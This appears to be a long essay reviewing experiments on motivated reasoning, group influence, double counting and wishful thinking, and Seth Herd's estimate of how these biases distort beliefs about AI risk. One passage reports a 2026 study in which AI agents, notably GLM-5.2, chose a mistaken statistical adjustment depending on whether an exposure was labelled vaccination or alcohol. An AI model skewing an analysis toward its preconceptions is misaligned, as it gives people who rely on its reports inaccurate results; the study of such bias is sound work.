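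| | System safe, before the test | Test sound, after "safe" | System safe, after "safe" | System safe, after "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (no wish) | 80% | 60% | 90% | 63% |
| Ben (no wish) | 20% | 34% | 37% | 10% |
| Cara (wants it to be safe) | 80% | 60% | 90% | 63% |

Someone who saw only their answers could not tell that Cara was biased and Ana wasn't, and more tests of this kind would not help.

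The political scientist Andrew Little proved a general version of this in *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025). Within his model, every motivated reasoner has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no wishes but different starting beliefs who would draw the same conclusions from any evidence. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* concludes that comparing how people with different politics or different starting beliefs respond to information therefore "has no diagnostic value" for detecting motivated reasoning. But showing that a pattern of beliefs could be rational does not show that wishes played no part in it.

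Baron and Jost made a related objection in 2019, arguing that the experiments Ditto and colleagues had pooled did not measure bias. Ditto, Clark and colleagues defended their analysis in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*. They had conceded in the original paper that rational explanations are "notoriously difficult to rule out completely". They thought such explanations less plausible when people rate a study's quality than when they say whether they accept its conclusion. The case of Ana and Ben shows that ratings of quality can also differ without bias, at least when people have to guess at the quality.

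### Experiments built to separate wishes from beliefs

In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to avoid the problem by having some participants rate a study before they knew its result. They ran four experiments with 4,010 people in total. Celniker's doctoral dissertation, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), describes the experiments in detail.

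One experiment, with 466 online participants in the main analysis, asked people to rate the methods of a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring American states. One state in each pair had the death penalty, and the study found that murder rates were lower in that state in eight of the ten pairs. About half the participants rated the methods before learning this result, and the others rated them afterwards.

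People's views on capital punishment made no difference to their ratings if they rated the methods without knowing the result. Among those who knew the result, supporters gave higher ratings than opponents. Knowing the result lowered strong opponents' ratings by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale but barely changed supporters' ratings. Across the four experiments, Celniker found that people were mainly too hard on unwelcome results, and less often too generous to welcome ones.

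An experiment on trigger warnings, with 463 participants, gave weaker results. Participants read a study that found the warnings did not reduce anxiety. Strong supporters of the warnings who knew this finding rated the study about 0.3 points lower than strong supporters who did not, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The blind ratings rule out one innocent explanation, that opponents of the death penalty have stricter standards or distrust comparisons between states. If they did, they would have given low ratings even without knowing the result. But Ana and Ben would also have agreed about the test beforehand and disagreed afterwards, so blinding alone doesn't rule out different starting beliefs as the explanation.

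Celniker's answer is based on the questions participants were asked. Several were about specific features of the study, such as whether ten pairs of states was a large enough sample, or how well the murder rate measures violent crime. Ana and Ben had to guess whether their test was sound, but anyone could see that the sample was ten pairs. If ten pairs seemed enough before the result was known, an unwelcome result is no reason to think they are too few. This answer works well for those questions but is weaker for some others, such as how valid the results were. Celniker averaged all the ratings because people's answers to the different questions were closely correlated, which suggests that some participants may have answered every question from one overall impression.

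Celniker also tried to separate wanting from believing, by asking people both whether they supported a policy and whether they thought it worked. When the analysis included both answers, only belief in the policy's effectiveness clearly predicted bias in the death-penalty experiment, and only support for the policy did so in the trigger-warning experiment. From all four experiments, Celniker and Ditto conclude that preferences and beliefs each had a separate effect. The details of this separation are hard to trust, because the two answers were strongly correlated and people's stated beliefs may already reflect their wishes, as Cara's 80 per cent did. The experiments give good evidence that knowing a result distorts how people judge a study's methods, but they don't establish how much of the distortion comes from desire.

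Other researchers have looked for situations with only one rational response. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, describe an experiment by Thaler in which people gave an estimate they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them either that the real figure was higher or that it was lower. Since they thought both equally likely, the message gave them no information about whether the source was truthful. They still trusted it more when it moved their beliefs in the direction they wanted.

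Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people learned things. Someone who updates rationally should reach the same belief from the same facts in any order. In their first experiment, participants read reasons for or against a real ballot proposition, and learned which party tended to support it either before or after reading them. If party loyalty had distorted their reading, the endorsement should have had more effect when it came first, but it did not. Participants did rate reasons as more persuasive when they agreed with them, as in the older studies, but that pattern is compatible with rational updating.

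In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari told participants nothing about parties and randomly assigned each person to argue for or against a proposition. Some participants knew their side from the start, while others learned it only after reading the information. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition. Among those who knew from the start, the gap was nearly 12 per cent.

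The two authors tentatively suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much of their time arguing. An AI company's lobbyist and a campaigner for a moratorium also spend much of their time arguing, and both usually know which side they are on before they read a new paper.

### Whether expertise protects

In Taber and Lodge's experiments, the most knowledgeable students were the most biased, perhaps because they knew more counterarguments. Dan Kahan found a similar pattern for numerical skill and called it "motivated numeracy".

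Kahan's participants had to interpret data on whether gun control reduces crime. Suppose, to use invented figures, that crime fell in 150 of 200 cities that banned carrying handguns, and in 42 of 50 cities that did not. That is 75 per cent of the cities with a ban and 84 per cent of those without, but a hasty reader who compares only 150 with 42 would conclude that the ban worked. According to *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, the most numerate participants read the data more accurately than others, but only when the correct reading suited their politics. They seemed to do the extra work only when the first impression was unwelcome, much as Dawson's participants did.

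The claim that skill increases bias has not held up well, and the essay on AI risk theory reports that this kind of effect has failed to replicate. McKenna and Dunning (2024) tested it in three studies with 2,799 participants. In the first two, people again read gun-control data more accurately when it suited their politics, but McKenna and Dunning rejected motivated numeracy as the explanation. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's revised political beliefs with those that unbiased updating would have produced. People who did better on a short test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased answer, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking made political bias worse.

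This is only partly reassuring, because according to the same essay's reading of the literature, intelligence and subject knowledge don't usually reduce bias either. Skilled people may make fewer errors overall, but those errors may still favor the conclusions they want.

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau used an experiment in which 71 teams of professional researchers analysed the same data to find out whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. Teams that favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones, because they had set up their statistical models differently. These were trained people doing their normal work, so the result bears more directly on AI researchers than results from students do. But Little's objection applies here too, because ideology was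 not assigned at random. Someone who favours immigration probably also expects it to do less harm, and may honestly find models that support that expectation more plausible.

Yang (2026) dealt with that objection more directly in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, though with AI agents instead of people. The agents analysed artificial medical records to decide whether an exposure caused a cancer. Yang labelled the exposure as alcohol in some runs and as Covid-19 vaccination in others, but kept the numbers the same. All the agents had previously rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

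In one set of records, the exposure was harmful, but a mistaken statistical adjustment hid part of the harm. The agent GLM-5.2 preferred that adjustment in 72 per cent of the vaccination runs and 40 per cent of the alcohol runs. To check whether GLM-5.2 had some general reason to think the adjustment more suitable for vaccines, Yang made a second set in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. GLM-5.2 then never preferred the adjustment for vaccination, but did so in 20 per cent of the alcohol runs. A general view about how to analyse vaccine data would not explain this reversal.

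Another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, never preferred the mistaken adjustment in either set. Yang calls the pattern in the other agents suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, by which he means protecting an existing belief. Since the agents had no obvious stake in the answer, confirmation bias may be the better name. A company that hands its safety analysis to an AI agent would keep its employees' wishes out of the analysis, but the agent's preconceptions might still bias it.

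### What carries over to AI professionals

Participants in these experiments were typically students earning course credit or online volunteers earning a small fee. They spent a few minutes on a political question that other people had written, and nothing in their lives depended on the answer. The half-point bias in Ditto's pooled experiments is therefore not an estimate of the bias among AI researchers. Researchers' bias could be smaller, because they spend years on their questions, know the technical evidence, and have colleagues who can correct them. It could also be larger, because their careers and friendships are involved and the evidence is more open to interpretation.

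The general tendency is more likely than its size to carry over to decisions about advanced AI. It appears in students, online volunteers and apparently professional researchers, and expertise doesn't reliably prevent it. Yang's results also fit the idea that bias requires room for judgment. When he told GLM-5.2 exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the gap between its conclusions about alcohol and vaccination fell from 88 to 54 percentage points. Many questions about advanced AI leave far more room for judgment than that more specific task did.

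The experiments cannot diagnose motivated reasoning in individuals. If a developer dismisses a worrying test result and a critic dismisses a reassuring one, they may be like Ana and Ben. Critics and developers start with very different beliefs about AI, so they would read many test results differently even if neither had anything to gain. Asking both to judge a test's design before they know the result, as in Celniker's method, could reveal more.

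Laboratory tasks also don't require people to decide how to break up the question, a step that matters a great deal in arguments about AI. The essay on AI risk theory contrasts two estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, gave each a probability, multiplied them and got about 5 per cent, which he later raised to 10. Nate Soares listed three broad conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the risk above 90 per cent.

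The structure alone can produce a difference of that size. Six steps at 60 per cent each give a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Three conditions at 40 per cent each give a 6 per cent chance of success, or a 94 per cent chance of disaster. None of those guesses looks extreme. A person who expects things to go well may find Carlsmith's list the natural way to think about the problem, while a person who expects the worst may prefer Soares's. The essay's author looked for experiments on how strongly such a choice affects people's conclusions, and found none close enough to use.

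## Experiments on group loyalty and shared error

Democrats and Republicans follow different news sources, so when they disagree about a fact, they may simply have learned different things. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation* by randomly assigning people new loyalties. Their two experiments had 1,411 American participants.

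The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* describes an experiment in which participants took a phony personality test and were then put on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, supposedly because of their answers. They then judged whether various statements were true. Some favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece. The teams were actually assigned at random, so members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain, on average, than members of Team Greece did. Members of both teams still accepted statements more readily when the statements favoured their own team.

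Hubeny and colleagues distinguished between how well people tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accept statements of any kind. In an invented example, someone on Team Spain accepts 70 per cent of the true statements favouring Spain and 40 per cent of the false ones, but 60 per cent of the true statements favouring Greece and 30 per cent of the false ones. By the standard measure, she is equally good at telling true statements from false ones for both teams, but she demands less evidence for claims that favour Spain. The researchers found this kind of shift.

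*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes the effect as small. But loyalty to a team based on a sham quiz is about as weak as loyalty gets, and an engineer who has spent six years at an AI company presumably feels a much stronger one. Her bias need not be proportionally larger, because she also knows far more about AI than most Americans know about Spanish Nobel laureates, which limits what she can persuade herself of.

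### Party labels and AI policy

Until recently, party loyalty gave American voters little guidance on AI. *How new issues become polarized*, which combines a survey of legislators with case studies, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy and attributes this partly to the lack of established signals about where each party stood. That may be changing. In a May 2026 poll reported by Axios (2026), 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year.

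*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports an experiment on parties and AI, which was part of a survey of almost 6,200 Americans. Toscano and Stone worked for the Institute for Family Studies, which had publicly opposed federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. They randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate who wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children, to limit state regulation of AI, or to speed up permits for power plants serving data centres.

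Trump voters and Harris voters both said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured liability. Republican leaders had twice tried to limit state regulation, but Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who shared that position, and those in several of the states surveyed were hostile to such candidates. At that point, many Republicans had apparently not adopted their leaders' position, although some may not have known what it was.

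This experiment tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes people's support for them. It did not test whether a party's endorsement changes people's views on AI. Cohen ran that kind of test on welfare policy in 2003. Toscano and Stone also asked people whether they agreed with quotations about AI from Pope Leo XIV, the investor Marc Andreessen and others, but removed the names so that the speakers' reputations would not affect the answers. If they had shown the names to half the respondents, they could have measured how much those reputations affect agreement.

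*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy on why AI had not become strongly polarising. In the experiment, politicising AI reduced its potential to mobilise people. This gives reason to doubt that every issue becomes more heated once politicians take it up, but it is little evidence about whether people's beliefs become less accurate. In another experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and scheduled for August to November 2026, participants think about one part of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

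All of these experiments concern the general public. For people who work on AI, the groups that matter most are probably companies and schools of thought, not political parties.

### How people come to agree without any loyalty

People can also come to share an error when they feel no loyalty to each other. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer, everyone's individual answers, or nothing. They earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each estimate close to the truth, and nothing for agreeing with anyone.

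Students who saw other people's answers moved their own closer to them, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up further from the middle of the group's range. Even so, these students became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

Suppose, for example, that the true answer is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120, for an average of 90. After seeing each other's guesses, they revise them to 85, 90 and 95. The average is still 90, so it is no more accurate than before. But anyone who consulted the group after the revision would see close agreement and might rule out 100, even though it was well within the original range.

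But the individuals have become more accurate on average. Lorenz and colleagues use a formula that makes the relationship exact:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Both kinds of error are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. In the example, the average individual error falls from 700 (100 + 600) to about 117 (100 + 17), entirely because diversity falls from 600 to about 17.

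In this experiment, the group's error fell slightly and diversity fell sharply, so by the formula the average individual error must have fallen too. The results therefore do not support the essay on AI risk theory, which cites the experiment as evidence that seeing other people's guesses makes both the average and the individual estimates worse. The group's slight improvement was partly luck, because most students guessed too low and a few enormous guesses inflated the average they saw, which pulled their guesses up towards the truth.

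Other experiments also found that individuals benefit. In one described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions, and their median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 on a 100-point scale after they saw each other's answers. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and concluded that the effect on the group depends both on how concentrated influence is in a few people and on how the first estimates are distributed. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces the Zurich results with a mathematical model, likewise concludes that the group's initial accuracy and diversity determine whether influence helps.

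An AI researcher may therefore be right to move towards her colleagues' estimates of a risk, since they may know things that she doesn't. But the resulting agreement can mislead people outside the group, such as a minister who asks five experts for advice and treats their shared view as five separate confirmations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The minister's mistake is called double counting. Suppose Dan, Eve and Femi want to know whether an AI system is safe, and all three start with a 50 per cent probability that it is, or odds of 1 to 1. Each then sees one independent piece of evidence. Dan sees a good test result, with a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of safety. Eve's evidence is weakly favourable, with a factor of 1.5, and Femi's is unfavourable, with a factor of 0.5.

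Dan announces odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. Eve trusts Dan, so she multiplies his 4 by her own 1.5 and announces 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. Neither has made a mistake. Femi doesn't realise that Eve's figure already includes Dan's, so she multiplies 4 by 6 by her own 0.5 and gets 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. The three pieces of evidence justify only 4 × 1.5 × 0.5, which is 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Femi's odds are four times too high because she has counted Dan's test twice.

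The error grows quickly as more people join in. If a fourth person with no evidence of her own treats all three announcements as independent, she multiplies 4 by 6 by 12 and gets 288 to 1. She is more than 99 per cent sure, though the evidence justifies only 75 per cent.

No one in this example wants the system to be safe or is afraid to disagree. If Dan's evidence had been a frightening test result instead, the group would have become far too sure that the system was dangerous. Eve could have prevented the problem by also giving the estimate she would have made without hearing from Dan, which was 60 per cent.

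Double counting makes it hard to interpret the number of experts who hold a view about AI. If a hundred researchers sign a statement about AI's risks, they may have reached that view separately, or ninety of them may have relied on the other ten. The same is true of a hundred employees who say their company's safety plan is sound.

### Herd's estimate of the total bias

In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd tries to estimate how far all these biases together might distort someone's beliefs about AI risk. Herd considers four steps in thinking: choosing how to frame the question, selecting evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. Herd gives each step one Bayes factor for the person's own bias and another for the influence of people they trust, then multiplies all eight.

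The table shows Herd's figures for four imaginary people, with the person's own bias first in each pair and the social influence second.

| | Very careful | Careful | Typical | In an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.05 × 1.05 | 1.25 × 1.25 | 1.25 × 1.25 | 1.5 × 1.5 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.9 × 2 | 2.5 × 4 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 × 1.06 | 1.12 × 1.12 | 1.12 × 1.12 | 1.4 × 1.4 |
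| Remembering evidence | 1.02 × 1.02 | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.1 × 1.1 | 1.2 × 1.2 |
| Product | 1.6 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 63.5 |
| After Herd's adjustment | 1.4 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 44.7 |
| A warranted 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

The adjustment allows for the fact that a person's biases don't always point the same way. (Herd rounds the percentages down, so 86 is nearer 87 and 69 is nearer 70.)

The bias can favour either conclusion. Given the same evenly balanced evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, one typical thinker could put the probability at 87 per cent and another at 13 per cent.

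Herd says these numbers are uncertain and invites readers to substitute their own. The framing figures are a "pure wild guess", and the memory figures have little evidence behind them. Herd left double counting out of the calculation because its size was too hard to guess, but suspects that for non-experts it may matter more than everything in the table. Herd does defend the claim that biases at different steps compound.

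The typical thinker and the careful one differ only in their selection figures, so these matter most. The typical thinker's figure, 1.9, is the odds ratio in Hart's analysis for people choosing articles that agree with their views. It measures which articles people pick, not how much those articles change their beliefs.

Suppose the arguments on a question are evenly balanced, each article has a Bayes factor of 1.2 for its own side, and a reader picks the agreeable one two times in three. After three articles, she has read one more for her side than against it, so her odds are too high by a factor of 1.2. After thirty, she has read ten more, so the factor is 1.2^10, or about 6.2. But if the agreeable articles all repeat the same two arguments, and she notices, the extra reading should hardly change her odds. The right figure could therefore be well below 1.9 or well above it. Herd also points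 out that experts have usually met the main arguments on both sides, so for them the question is which ones they take seriously.

The evaluation figures have a similar problem. Herd converts a 12 per cent difference in people's ratings of evidence into a Bayes factor of 1.12, but there is no fixed way to convert ratings into odds. As with Ana and Ben, some of that difference may not be bias.

The social figures are mostly copied from the individual ones. Herd found some support for the evaluation figure in a 2024 analysis by Ou and Ho, in which a source's credibility explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in how people judged evidence. Herd found no good study of selection without major confounds. The individual and social figures may also overlap. In Taber and Lodge's experiment, students chose arguments by looking at which group had made them, so their choices already reflected group loyalty.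 Multiplying a result like that by a separate social factor could count the same loyalty twice, as Femi did with Dan's test.

Herd's adjustment is questionable too. The essay's text describes it as multiplying the total by 0.7, but the table applies the 0.7 only to the part of the total above 1. For the typical thinker, that gives 1 + 0.7 × (9 − 1), or 6.6. The formula's result depends on whether the question asks about "safe" or "dangerous". A bias that multiplies the odds of "safe" by 9 multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by 1/9. Putting 1/9 into the formula gives about 0.38, which is equivalent to a bias of 2.6 in favour of "safe", rather than 6.6.

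Applying the 0.7, which is still a guess, to the logarithm removes this inconsistency. Bayes factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and reducing the logarithm by 30 per cent has the same effect in both directions. The typical thinker's factor becomes 9 to the power of 0.7, about 4.7, which turns a warranted 50 per cent into 82 per cent.

The next table shows how a warranted 50 per cent changes under different assumptions. Each of the last three rows uses the logarithm and leaves out one group of figures.

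| Assumption | Typical thinker | Careful thinker |
|---|---|---|
| All eight figures, no adjustment | 90% | 74% |
| Herd's adjustment | 87% | 70% |
| Adjustment applied to the logarithm | 82% | 68% |
| Without the framing figures | 77% | 60% |
| Without the social figures | 68% | 59% |
| Without the selection figures | 65% | 65% |

Even the lower figures would matter for decisions about AI. A regulator who thinks a system is 65 per cent likely to be safe, when the evidence justifies only 50, underestimates the chance of danger by almost a third. But these results depend on guesses, and they assume that most of the biases push in the same direction. If the typical thinker's two selection biases pushed against the others, the unadjusted product would fall from 9 to about 0.6, and the overall bias would favour the opposite conclusion.

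As a rough check, Herd cites large differences between American parties over matters of fact, including a 57-point gap on whether the 2020 presidential election was stolen. This is weak support because the gap compares how many people in each party hold a belief, not how far bias has moved any one person's estimate. The gap also includes the effects of different news sources. Herd counts these effects as social bias, but news sources could mislead someone who had no wish to believe either answer.

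### When confidence is justified

Herd concludes that nearly everyone is too confident about complex questions. One commenter agreed that overconfidence is the more common mistake but objected to dismissing confidence altogether, because someone who understands the arguments on every side of a dispute may correctly see a flaw that other experts have missed. The commenter added that people who think they are in this position are usually wrong, so they should be very, but not infinitely, suspicious of themselves. Other readers said that some people are too cautious, and two reported that their own forecasts or quiz answers had been underconfident.

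Herd's estimate can't identify these people. Suppose a researcher is 95 per cent sure of something (odds of 19 to 1) and her evidence fully justifies that confidence. If she assumed she was a typical thinker and divided her odds by 6.6, her confidence would fall to 74 per cent and become less accurate.

Herd agreed that people can often be confident about narrow questions they have studied for a long time, but warned that this confidence tends to spread to larger questions. Kahneman and Klein saw the same danger in fractionated expertise.

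## Experiments that raise the stakes

Participants in most of the experiments behind Herd's figures had little to gain or lose from their answers, and people might reason better about something that mattered to them. Experimenters can raise either of the two kinds of stake that Bénabou and Tirole distinguished. They can pay more for correct answers, which raises the stake in accuracy. They can also make participants gain or lose depending on which answer is true. This gives participants a stake in the outcome, because they hope for one answer but can't make it true by choosing it.

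### Paying a month's income for the right answer

In 1986, the economist Richard Thaler complained that colleagues dismissed experiments on bias by saying, "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this claim on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions with no reward for accuracy, then two more that could earn a bonus. The researchers randomly set the bonus at about $1.30 or about $130, and the larger sum was more than the typical student's monthly income.

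The questions covered four well-known biases. One was base-rate neglect. In an example of this, 1 per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. A woman who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer, because healthy women are so much more common, but most people guess far higher. Another was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. In one question, students said whether light takes more or fewer minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter than a number generated from their own phone number and birth year, and then estimated the time. The other tasks were the Wason card problem and two trick questions. In one trick question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball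 seems to cost 10 shillings but costs 5.

Students who could win the large bonus spent about 40 per cent longer on their answers, but they did hardly any better. The last column of the table gives the largest improvement that is statistically compatible with the data.

| Task | Correct, $1.30 bonus | Correct, $130 bonus | Largest plausible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
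| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract rule | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, rule about under-age drinking | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. Anchoring was about as strong as before, with estimates rising by roughly half a point for each extra point in the irrelevant number.

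Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps when people only need to distrust their first answer. Anyone can check that a ball at 10 shillings and a bat at 110 come to 120. But people who don't know how to combine a base rate with a test result are unlikely to work it out by looking at the question for longer. Across the tasks, an extra minute went with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about human extinction. The students also had little idea that they were wrong. Their average confidence on the card problems was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 14 per cent of all answers to the abstract version were right.

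Experts expected money to help more than it did. Before releasing the results, Enke and colleagues told 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students how participants had performed without a bonus and asked them to predict performance with one. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25 per cent with the small bonus and by another 25 per cent with the large one. They correctly predicted that the errors would not disappear, but nine in ten of the clearly wrong predictions were too optimistic.

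An AI company could make the base-rate mistake with a safety test. If 1 per cent of its systems were deceptive and the test had the same error rates as the mammogram, about 92 per cent of the flagged systems would be honest. Unlike the students, who had at most 100 minutes, the company could hire a statistician to work this out.

The experiment is good evidence that large rewards don't correct ordinary errors of reasoning. But none of its tasks tested motivated reasoning, since the students had no reason to want, for example, the ball to cost 10 shillings.

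### Hoping for one answer

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. About half played farmers, who would receive more real money if the price was high. The rest played bakers, who would receive more if it was low. Both groups could also earn a bonus for accuracy.

On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Cautious players had a reason to do the opposite, because a farmer who predicts a low price at least wins the accuracy bonus if the price is low. The difference falls to £390 if the analysis includes 13 students who admitted to sometimes reporting something other than their best guess.

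Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, ran a modified version online and found the reverse, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. They report paying a participation fee and a reward for accuracy, but mention no payment that depended on the wheat price. If there was none, their farmers and bakers had no real stake in the wheat price. Huseynov and colleagues also asked cattle producers to predict the market prices of bulls they had seen on video. The producers were too optimistic, but this bias disappeared among those who received more information about the bulls.

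Wishful thinking has appeared more reliably when people face something unpleasant. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran five experiments with 1,714 people. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam saw striped patches, each for about a seventh of a second, and said whether each one leaned left or right. If a patch leaned in one particular direction, they had a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds of answering, whatever their answer. They correctly identified 72 per cent of the harmless patches and 69 per cent of the threatening ones.

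The next three experiments took place online and used losses of money instead of shocks. The gap in accuracy was about 17 percentage points for similar patches, 4 for a sequence of eight patches, and 8 when people had to say whether a screen contained more red or blue dots. Across the first four experiments, people were right about 78 percent of the harmless patterns and 70 percent of the threatening ones.

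Distraction by fear seems unlikely to explain these results, because people would then have done better overall when there was no threat. Removing the threat raised average accuracy by less than three points in one experiment and hardly at all in another. The bias also doesn't seem to come from a belief that giving the harmless answer would protect people. Of those asked, 81 per cent knew that their answers had no effect on the losses, and they were about as biased as everyone else.

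Ambiguity made the bias worse in all four experiments. With the shocks, the gap was about 8 points for the patches that were hardest to read and about 2.5 points for the others. Mayraz similarly found a difference between farmers and bakers of £635 on the charts that left students least confident and £269 on the rest. Both results fit Kunda's view that evidence limits motivated reasoning. It is much harder to tell whether a new AI system will stay under human control than whether a patch leans left or right.

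### Larger stakes and larger bonuses

Both Mayraz and Engelmann's team varied how much people stood to gain or lose, but neither showed that larger stakes increase the bias. For 26 of the students, Mayraz halved the money that depended on the wheat price. The gap between farmers and bakers was £260 in this group and £495 among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

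Engelmann and colleagues compared losses of 10 pence with losses of £5. People said they were more anxious about the larger loss, but their bias grew by only about 3 percentage points. That increase could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 6 points. In both conditions, each loss took a fifth of people's starting money, so losing £5 may not have felt fifty times worse than losing 10 pence.

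Larger rewards for accuracy did not reliably reduce wishful thinking. When Mayraz offered bonuses of up to £1, £2 and £5, the gaps between farmers and bakers were £298, £569 and £645, though the apparent increase could be due to chance. In Engelmann's first three experiments, people took longer to answer when the bonus was 20 to 200 times larger, but they were no more accurate and no less biased. These results count against models such as Bénabou's, in which people deceive themselves less when their own mistakes do them more harm.

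The experiment with dots was different, because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who said they sometimes counted were less biased when the bonus was large. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed little bias under either bonus. People chose whether to count, so the counters may have differed from the others in other ways. Even so, the pattern suggests that rewards reduce wishful thinking when they lead people to collect better evidence. If the same is true in AI companies, paying for more safety tests should reduce bias more than rewarding people for correctly interpreting the tests they already have.

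### Fear of loss and hope of utopia

Engelmann's fifth experiment compared losses with gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a certain pattern appeared, while the other half gained 50 pence each time. Over 32 rounds, both groups could expect to end up with £8. The people who faced losses were biased by about 14 percentage points towards the answer they wanted, while those who could gain money were biased by about 5 points in the opposite direction.

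This experiment doesn't support the suspicion that hopes of a utopia, in which AI has ended disease and poverty, distort people's judgement. It fits better with the idea that people who dread a catastrophe persuade themselves it won't happen. But the evidence on gains is mixed. Mayraz's farmers and bakers could gain but not lose money from the wheat price, and they still predicted the prices they wanted. The slight pessimism in Engelmann's experiment may have been a kind of insurance, since people who answered "no gain" could still get the accuracy bonus if they were right. Among participants who described themselves as risk-seeking, the pessimism was small and could have been chance.

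The sums were the same in both groups, so the difference seems to have come from whether people saw the money as already theirs. An AI founder who already counts on a fortune, or on a cure for a parent's illness, might react to a warning about AI as a threatened loss. Hopes of a utopia could then distort judgement just as fear of a loss does. This is speculation, since the participants had only a few pounds at stake.

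Some participants leaned towards the answer they feared rather than the reassuring one. A person's bias in one half of the rounds correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half, so these differences between people were more than noise. There was also weak evidence that people who habitually expect the worst were less prone to wishful thinking. If such people are more likely to take up work on AI risk, campaigners as a group could exaggerate the danger, but none of the experiments here tested that.

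### Judging the death of everyone

People may also fail to grasp how much is at stake. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those who did whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought that extinction was much worse than near-extinction, because it also prevents all future generations from existing.

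The table shows how many people agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder about long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
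| Humanity reaches a utopia if it survives | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The researchers replicated their own study with the American and Oxford samples. The original results mostly held up, though the effect of the sterility version on Americans fell just short of statistical significance. Schubert and colleagues also asked the standard question of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the usual order, 24 said the second difference was greater.

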